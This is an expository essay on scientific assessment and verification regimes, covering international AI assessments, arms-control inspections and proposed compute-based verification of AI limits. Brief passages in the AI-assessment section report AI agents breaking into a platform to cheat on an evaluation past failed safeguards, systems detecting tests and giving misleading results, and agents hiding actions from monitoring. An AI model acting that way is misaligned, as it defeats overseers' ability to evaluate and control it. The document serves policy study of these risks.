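The governor of Minnesota tried to arrange a version of Kantrowitz's science court in 1977, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line. The farmers wanted the hearing to cover whether the line was needed and why it had to cross their land, not only its effects on health. The hearing never took place. Kantrowitz's design included careful procedures for debate between scientists, but it depended on the two sides agreeing which questions to debate.

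### Two international assessments of AI

Governments have commissioned two scientific assessments of AI, the first at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an advisory panel for the first assessment, with one member nominated by each of 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries). More than 100 experts contributed, and Yoshua Bengio, who also helped to write the EU code, chairs the project. He and the other independent experts had full discretion over the content, so the nominees could comment on it but not veto it.

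In the International AI Safety Report, experts record major disagreements instead of voting on them. In the first full edition, in 2025, they wrote that some researchers found it implausible that people would lose control of AI, while others thought it likely. Governments receive each edition before an international AI summit. The experts make no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) on its page *International AI safety report 2026*.

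The other assessment comes from the UN. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) in 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. They come from all the UN's regional groups and include two Americans and two Chinese. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. Some, such as Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, work for companies with a stake in AI.

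The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, three months after its first meeting. The panel calls the report a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. This lets 40 people publish quickly, but governments can't tell from the report which members disagreed with which findings. The panel is more open about gaps in the evidence. For example, it could not say how far AI raises the risk that terrorists would start a pandemic, or how well existing rules on AI work in practice.

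The panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part only at working level, and that the panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

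In September the panel published a shorter brief on an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which AI agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the panel concluded that the agents had pursued a goal nobody gave them, which was to cheat on an evaluation, and that several layers of safeguards had failed. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that, on the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. The countries almost certainly negotiated their declaration before the brief came out, so the timing is not evidence that the panel influenced them.

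### How the AI assessments measure up

The dispute over AI is partly factual, so both assessments meet the first premise. Evidence can help show whether safeguards can contain a capable agent, for example. But Bengio distinguishes what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* he places experts' remaining disagreement in the second category. The UN panel also has to leave out military AI, because the resolution that created it covers only civilian uses. This excludes many of the questions on which the American and Chinese governments most need to reassure each other.

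Neither assessment really meets the second premise. By the definition used here, both are literature reviews with unusually broad participation. Governments helped choose the people involved, which is an advantage over an assessment by one country's experts. But the opposing sides have not agreed on a specific question, a method for answering it, or what result would change their minds. For example, a company that thinks its safeguards are adequate has not committed to accept any finding to the contrary. The UN panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and developers hold much of the best evidence about frontier AI.

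They do worst on the third premise. The United Nations (2026) describes the Global Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share best practices, so the governments in Geneva had no rule to adopt or reject. UN News (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments not to wait. However, he couldn't set them a deadline. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's term runs into 2029.

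The ozone panels matter because governments have already agreed to review a set of rules when the panels report their findings. No such rules exist for frontier AI, and the AI panel can't create them. This is probably a bigger problem than the chairs' refusal to recommend policies. Kantrowitz's judges would not have recommended any either, and the ozone panels mostly set out options.

A closer equivalent to the farm-scale trials would be a joint test of one disputed claim, such as whether a developer's monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to hide its actions. Governments and developers would agree beforehand on the attacks, the number of trials and the pass mark. Tanner and colleagues found broad support for independent evaluation at a meeting of AI policy specialists in July, but not for any particular test.

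Such a test would have to be much quicker than the farm trials. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. The British trials lasted three years. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of about 35 to 500 over the same period, so the results would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. It would make more sense to agree on a procedure and repeat it for each new system.

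AI systems also pose a problem that weeds don't. The panel warns that leading systems are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. Developers and governments could accept the same test in good faith and both be wrong about what a pass meant. They would therefore need to agree on how to revise the test when someone found a flaw, which the scientists in Geneva in 1958 had not done.

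## Verification regimes in arms control

Verification means gathering evidence about what a party to an agreement is doing and judging from that evidence whether the party is keeping its commitments.

Transparency provides evidence but doesn't include a judgement about whether a state has kept its commitments. A government that publishes its military budget is being transparent, but if it never promised to limit the budget, there is nothing to comply with. Enforcement is whatever others do to a violator after that judgement has been made. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, can find that a state has broken its commitments but has to leave sanctions to the UN Security Council, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

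American intelligence found the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk six years before the Soviet government agreed to give it up. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that enforcement typically fails like this even when detection works, because officials in Washington avoid acting on violations in order to protect the arms control process. If so, better inspections alone would achieve little.

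Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide. Nearly 40% provide none. Others have states report on themselves or let them raise concerns with each other. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

### From declaration to judgement

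A verification regime usually begins with a declaration, in which each party lists what it has and where. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and exchanged lists of the missiles, launchers and sites. Such lists make cheating easier to prove, because a banned missile at an unlisted site is a violation whatever explanation its owner offers.

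Inspectors then carry out a baseline inspection, visiting the declared sites to check the list. Under the INF Treaty, they did this between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect. An error at this stage can last for years because later inspectors look for changes from the baseline. If a state hides ten missiles before the first count, no later count will show them as missing.

Routine inspections normally take place at declared sites and within a yearly quota. Short notice keeps the host from removing evidence of violations before inspectors arrive. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, inspectors named the site only after they had arrived in the country. The host then had nine hours to take them there and could not remove missiles or launchers from the site in the meantime.

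Remote monitoring covers the time between inspections. The IAEA uses cameras and seals, and states watch each other with satellites. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and finds that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Mutual inspection is hard to copy in a large treaty because there are so many pairs of states. The Chemical Weapons Convention, with 193 members, has more than 18,000.

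The United States and Russia judged each other's compliance and took disputes to a joint commission, while the IAEA draws its own conclusion about each state every year. For India, Israel and Pakistan, the agency concluded that the items "to which safeguards had been applied remained in peaceful activities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. All three countries have nuclear weapons, but the conclusion is still true because it covers only the items they have opened to inspection.

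### Probability and timeliness

Inspectors can't look at everything, so a regime's designers have to decide how likely detection should be and how soon it must come. The IAEA concedes that it can't provide absolute assurance, and it aims to deter states through "the risk of early detection".

The International Atomic Energy Agency designs its inspections to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect such a loss within about a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months if the material is in spent fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb.

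These goals depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a passage from the agency's glossary that assumes the state has already built the necessary facilities and made and tested the rest of the bomb. That assumption is cautious, but the one-month goal is less so, because the agency estimates that a state could convert plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. Inspectors could therefore meet their goal and still be weeks too late. The important measure is the response window, the time between the discovery of a violation and the point after which nobody can undo the violator's gain.

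The probability of detection depends on how many items inspectors check. Suppose a state declares 1,000 items and 10 of the entries are false. If inspectors choose 100 items at random and always recognise a false one, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − C(990, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 65%,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 200 inspections the chance rises to about 89%. Doubling the work doesn't double the chance, and reaching 95% would take nearly 260 inspections. If only one entry were false, 100 inspections would find it just 10% of the time. This is why designers have to decide in advance how small a violation they can afford to miss.

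In the earlier example of two states tempted to race, inspection deterred cheating for the smaller prize once the chance of detection passed one third. Deterring cheating for the larger prize required a chance of more than seven ninths, or about 78%. A sample of 100 would be enough only for the smaller prize, but a sample of 200 would be enough for both.

Inspectors can also raise the odds of finding a false entry by repeating the inspection. If they draw a new random sample of 100 entries every year and the same 10 entries stay false, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one within three years. That is soon enough to catch a slow violation but too late for one that achieves its aim in six months.

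Sampling declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones. In the 1990s, after discovering undeclared nuclear activities in some states, the IAEA began to assess each state as a whole, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement giving inspectors wider access. The agency still depends partly on luck and outside help to find secret activities. For example, Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

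### The nuclear test ban

Disagreement over verification determined the form of the first major nuclear agreement. Seismometers couldn't distinguish every underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union argued about how many sites of suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could visit each year. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 visits on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not go above three.

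The difference between three and seven inspections a year affected the odds of catching a secret test. Suppose there were 70 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors picked at random. Seven visits would catch at least one test 42% of the time, and three visits only 20% of the time. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The two governments also had concerns that the odds could not settle. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies, and President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty.

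In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, with Britain, to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions without entering its territory. The treaty does not provide for inspectors or require declarations. Underground tests remained legal as long as their debris stayed inside the testing country.

The United States and Britain had offered a ban of this kind a year earlier, but the Soviet Union had rejected it. The difficulty of verification therefore explains the treaty's scope much better than its timing, which probably had more to do with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the Soviet quarrel with China. The treaty largely ended the dispute over fallout, although France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The dispute over testing itself continued, and the United States and the Soviet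 Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

### Inspecting missiles

The INF Treaty allowed much more intrusive inspection. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how up to 30 American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and checked what left the gate. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

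The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

The Americans had first asked for far more. In the early 1980s they proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet side refused (Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019). American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit plants that worked on stealth technology and radar. The two sides settled for narrower access. Even after they had agreed on the limits, arguments about verification continued until the last stages of the negotiations and delayed the treaty. This is good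 evidence that inspections mattered to the settlement. But the Soviet leadership had also changed, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement much more than his predecessors had.

New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Ten could take place at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. The two governments carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about movements and other changes.

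If one deployed missile in 20 had carried extra warheads, a year's ten random counts would have found at least one only about 40% of the time. But the notifications also helped, because inspectors could check whether a missile was where its owner had reported it to be. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year. Both countries said they would respect the limits until the treaty expired in February 2026. Satellite images could still show the silos, but not how many warheads the missiles inside carried.

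### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification regime. When Britain proposed a ban in 1968, it said that verification wasn't technically possible. In 1969 the United States decided that biological weapons were of little military use and gave them up, so it had less reason to insist on inspections when the convention was negotiated.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The programme stayed largely hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four of its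 laboratories in January 1991. Their hosts were evasive, but the experts left convinced that the work was military. Inspections might therefore have exposed the programme earlier, although these experts had a defector who could tell them where to look.

Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a verification protocol in 1995. The draft provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, saying it would not detect cheating and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The first objection was partly fair, because a laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with the same equipment and clean up in hours. But the draft could have deterred some violations even if it did not detect all of them.

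The members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a new working group in December 2022 and asked it to finish before their next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. The convention still had no inspectors in 2026, and Wan and colleagues cite it as a warning of what could happen to rules on military AI.

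### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors routinely visit declared sites. A member that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. Inspectors can arrive with 12 hours' notice, and the accused state can't refuse them. Only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's 41-member council can stop the inspection.

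No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of one may work so well that nobody needs to use it, just as ports rarely had to detain tankers, but governments have still suspected violations. After a nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of running a secret chemical weapons programme and invited the OPCW to test samples in England, but did not request an inspection in Russia.

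A state that accuses another of a violation and requests an inspection takes several risks. Inspectors may find nothing, the request may reveal what the accuser's spies know, and the accused state may request an inspection in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments don't use these inspections against a violator with a powerful ally. They suggest that a future AI treaty should let unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. Someone would still have to decide how unusual a reading must be, and a low threshold would produce many false alarms.

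### When inspections expose secrets

Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors learn too much. They describe a deal in which state B promises not to arm and state A monitors it. In each period, a secret effort by B succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. A also finds out when B succeeds, so the total chance of discovery is *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, B keeps its promise if

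[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *S* is the benefit that A can withdraw as punishment, *G* is what B gains by succeeding and *k* is what the attempt costs.

With the invented values *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, the right side is 4, and *τ* has to be at least one third. If *G* rises to 80, *τ* has to be at least two thirds. This minimum is the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, because the more A's inspectors see, the better A can plan an attack. At some point A would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. If that point comes at *τ* = one half, a deal is possible when *G* is 50 but not when it is 80.

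If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. B could accept perfect monitoring at no risk, and A would be no worse off than without a deal, since it would see any cheating at once. Every failure to reach a deal in the model therefore comes from the trade-off between transparency and security. Real negotiations can also fail because one side doesn't want limits. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides have to be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce it.

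Iraq is the strongest case for Coe and Vaynman's argument. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. American officials concluded that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had been hiding how Saddam Hussein protected himself. The United States had been trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Nearly all the obstruction took place at sensitive sites such as his palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

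The trade-off also helps to explain why the great powers limited warships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. Spies could see a battleship under construction, so no country had to admit inspectors. But spies couldn't reliably detect modest excesses in tonnage, such as those of the oversized Italian and Japanese cruisers. Limits on armies would have needed inspections, and Britain feared that these would show how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

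Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the calculation does not show that the trade-off caused that spending.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines which technologies make this problem worst. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so the paper looks at two more specific features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

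| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles | Warships: limits checked by spies or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections of a narrow range of sites | Cyber weapons and drones: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". Of the 24 technologies they examined, five fell into it at some point, including modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. The only arms control agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks verification.

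Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as spacecraft gained more uses. In 1967 governments could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because satellites had few uses and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and three rounds of talks failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could in principle help, but that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

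It is hard to tell from outside what a nuclear plant is for, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But the equipment has few other uses, so an inspector learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they saw that inspections could reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

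An American proposal to freeze the number of missiles failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks produced missile limits in 1972. Either theory can explain the difference. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the Soviet military's decision to move its missiles into silos, while civilian rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the case can't show which mattered more. More generally, only five technologies fall in the dead zone, which makes it hard to rule out other explanations for the missing agreements, including simple unwillingness to give up useful weapons.

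### Managed access and other replies

Arms control inspections usually protect secrets through managed access, which lets inspectors see enough to answer one question while the host hides the rest. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hides has nothing to do with chemical weapons. New START warheads were covered during inspections for the same reason, since inspectors needed to count them but not see their design.

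Managed access works best when inspectors have a narrow question to answer. They can count the warheads on a missile while learning little else, but it is much harder to determine what a laboratory is for without looking at its research. A state that is cheating can also misuse its right to hide things, so inspectors have to decide how much concealment is suspicious.

Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways around the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state complies, though Iraq's experience shows why a state might not trust the inspectorate to keep its secrets. Better sensors can replace some visits. Open societies have fewer secrets to lose and are easier to monitor from outside, so they should reach agreements with each other more easily.

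Vaynman argues in a later book, described in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty after social unrest or a change of leader can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise to power seems to fit this argument, because his government decided that its generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up in the dead zone. They suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production. A poison gas attack is far easier to observe than a hidden stockpile. But other states learn of a violation only after the damage is done, so they have no chance to respond if the first use is decisive.

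## Verifying limits on AI development

Limits on developing AI could apply earlier than limits on its use, but inspectors would need something definite to check. They could, at least in principle, verify that a developer runs no more than 100,000 advanced chips. A ban on building "dangerous AI" is too vague, because two governments could study the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous.

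### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could cap the number of advanced chips that a country or company holds and require it to report where they are. It could cap the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. It could also require developers to test each new model before releasing it widely, for example to see whether it helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and to hold back any model that fails.

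Limits on chips are the easiest to check, because inspectors can count the chips. Limits on training runs are harder, because a run is over by the time anyone asks about it and inspectors have to reconstruct its size from records. Rules on testing are harder still, because inspectors have to confirm that the developer released the same model it tested, and both sides have to accept the test.

Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard, but no comparable test can yet show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors could still confirm that a developer had run an agreed test and reported the true score, but a passing score would not prove that the model was safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers how to find out whether a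 country has kept the rules it accepted, and treats the choice of rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Why most proposals start with compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for building an agreement around compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. First, unlike data and code, which take up almost no space, large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Second, sellers can refuse to supply chips. Third, computing operations can be counted, so a treaty can set a numerical limit.

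Chip production is also unusually concentrated. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made reasonably advanced chips, and three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominated production of the most advanced ones. A record of who owns each chip could therefore begin at the factory.

Governments already use compute in this way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers supply the compute figures, and Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check them.

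AI looks hard to inspect partly because AI chips have many civilian uses. Baker and colleagues reduce this problem by covering only large-scale activity, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A hospital or university laboratory with a few dozen chips would not have to admit inspectors, so inspectors would see less by accident, although a large data centre may still have military customers.

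A fixed limit on compute can also become outdated. Programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so the limit permits more capable models every year. The compute used to train leading models has meanwhile doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer near the frontier.

Small training runs can matter too. Adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. A finished model can also perform better if it does more computation on each question, and this extra computation doesn't count as training.

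A deeper problem is that the number of operations only indirectly measures what a model can do. Ansari quotes Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". This is a strong objection to using compute as the only test of danger, but a weaker one to using it to choose which projects to examine more closely, since a developer that has spent months running thousands of chips has probably built something worth testing.

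Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given capability out of reach forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They think verification should cover the most advanced AI development, so that people have time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities become cheap. Governments could gain more time by also restricting chip production, but at a high cost.

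### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues adapt a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear inspections. It comes down to four questions about a country that has declared its chips and what it did with them:

1. Did it really do what it declared?
2. Did the declared work comply with the rules?
3. Did it use the declared chips for anything else?
4. Does it have any large collection of chips that it has not declared?

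Good answers to three of these questions don't make up for a bad answer to the fourth. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation under each of the first three and a 20% chance under the last. A country that wanted to cheat would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to catch, so the system's overall chance of catching it would be roughly 20%.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest verification system used for each of three types of nuclear agreement. That record is encouraging, but few states are known to have tested those systems with a serious violation. The IAEA's earlier system did much worse. It concentrated on declared facilities, and its inspectors failed to notice secret ones built by Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. According to experts, one possible reason is that negotiators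 had expected national intelligence agencies to find and report such sites. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would also leave secret ones uninspected.

### The main methods and how ready they are

Ansari sorted 20 hardware methods into four levels of readiness, using published work instead of new tests. These are some of the ratings.

| Method | What it could help establish | Readiness |
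|---|---|---|
| **Data-centre inspection** | How many chips a site has | Usable now |
| **Power monitoring** | Whether a site is running a large number of chips | Usable now for rough detection |
| **Chip register** | Who holds each chip | Near-term |
| **Location checks by software** | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| **Metering built into chips** | How many operations a chip has carried out | Needs research |
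| **Cryptographic proof of training** | How a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| **Off-switches built into chips** | Whether a chip has a licence to run | Needs research |
| **Joint approval of training runs, enforced by cryptography** | Whether all parties agreed to a run | Speculative |

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identity number and track it from manufacture to disposal, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Software could then check a chip's location by having a server at a known place send the chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 km from the server. Researchers whom Ansari cites think a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

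Data-centre inspection needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct costs would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear inspections. Governments might object to revealing where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons, which was surely more sensitive information.

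Inspectors can't tell what chips have been computing just by counting them. They would probably need monitoring features in the hardware. Chips could count their own operations, or save snapshots of a model during training so that inspectors could later rerun a few segments of the training and compare the results. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters and a protected area for confidential work, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and the protected area for security in shared data centres. According to one estimate that Ansari cites, chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop proper metering, and it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, an agreement signed today could not rely on metering for at least five years.

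Ansari's main finding is that the methods a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. Delay could make a register or a metering requirement harder to impose, because only a few companies now make the best chips and China is investing heavily in making its own.

Baker and colleagues suggest attaching separate devices to existing chips, which would avoid the wait for new ones. The devices could either record the data that passes between chips or measure the chips' power use. Precise checks might need a device for every chip, or millions in total. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

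The records from these devices would include some of the most valuable secrets in the industry, so inspectors couldn't take them away. Instead, a secure computer that both sides had examined could analyse the data and release only a short answer, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal compliance and nothing else. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted related technology with the AI company Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues do not consider existing versions secure enough for use between rival states.

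Some designs would also limit what chips can do, for example by slowing or stopping a chip unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. This would enforce limits as well as verify them. Countries that import their chips would have good reason to refuse, since whoever controlled the licences could shut down part of their economy. Several researchers propose requiring a group of governments to approve licensing decisions together, but nobody has worked out the details.

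Whistleblower channels need much less preparation. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which employees could see some of what their employer had declared and regularly meet inspectors in person. They could report a false declaration anonymously, perhaps for a reward. The programme would cover only violations of the agreement and would keep the reports private. How well the channels would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their employer or government. Large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know about violations.

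Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing as one of six layers of verification. The others are features inside chips, the two types of attached device, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, so one could fail without ruining the system. But their working paper had not gone through formal peer review, and nobody has built or tested most of the technology.

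Governments might reasonably start verifying limits on AI before the technology for doing so is ready. Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. IAEA inspections, for example, began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. He recommends that governments begin with an incomplete system for AI but give it the legal powers to expand quickly, while engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets.

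### Inspections that start automatically

States have never used challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because requesting one means accusing another state. In work for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén and colleagues outline how an AI treaty could avoid the need for an accusation.

One proposal is a global monitoring network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any readings that companies volunteered. If a site's data looked unusual enough, inspectors would visit automatically. States could still request inspections, and the largest sites would get routine visits.

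Suppose the network monitored 500 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of the compliant ones each month. Inspectors would make about 60 unnecessary visits a year. Raising the threshold for flagging a site until only 0.1% were wrongly flagged would reduce that to about six, but inspectors would also miss more violations. Some false alarms might be useful, because a visit would be less of an insult if inspectors regularly visited compliant sites.

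Automatic triggers would deal only with the initial accusation, so the later steps would still be political. A government could refuse to let the inspectors in, although negotiators could define refusal as a violation. Someone would also have to decide what the inspectors' findings meant, and other governments would have to decide whether to respond.

The inspectorate might also struggle to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI capabilities to change every six to 24 months, so the inspectorate would have to revise its procedures constantly, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 have barely needed to change.

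### How long a verified pause could last

All these methods cost money, and they help only if a government learns of a violation while it can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, taking into account both cost and timely detection. The model's inputs are illustrative, so the dates it gives are not forecasts.

Gan first asks how long a country six months behind the leader would take to catch up if only the leader stopped. In the main example, it takes 12 months. The follower's progress slows because it initially gets 81% of that progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less left to learn as it gets closer. It then has to rely more and more on its own, slower research.

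In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the rate at which borrowed ideas close the gap and *u* is the follower's progress from borrowed ideas divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is about 13% a month, *T* is 12 months. With the same six-month lead, a follower that borrowed nothing would need only six.

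Now suppose both countries agree to pause research that makes AI more capable, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. In the model, four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. The later in the pause a secret programme began, the less time it would therefore take to catch up. It would take 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it began after one year and 5.74 months if it began after two.

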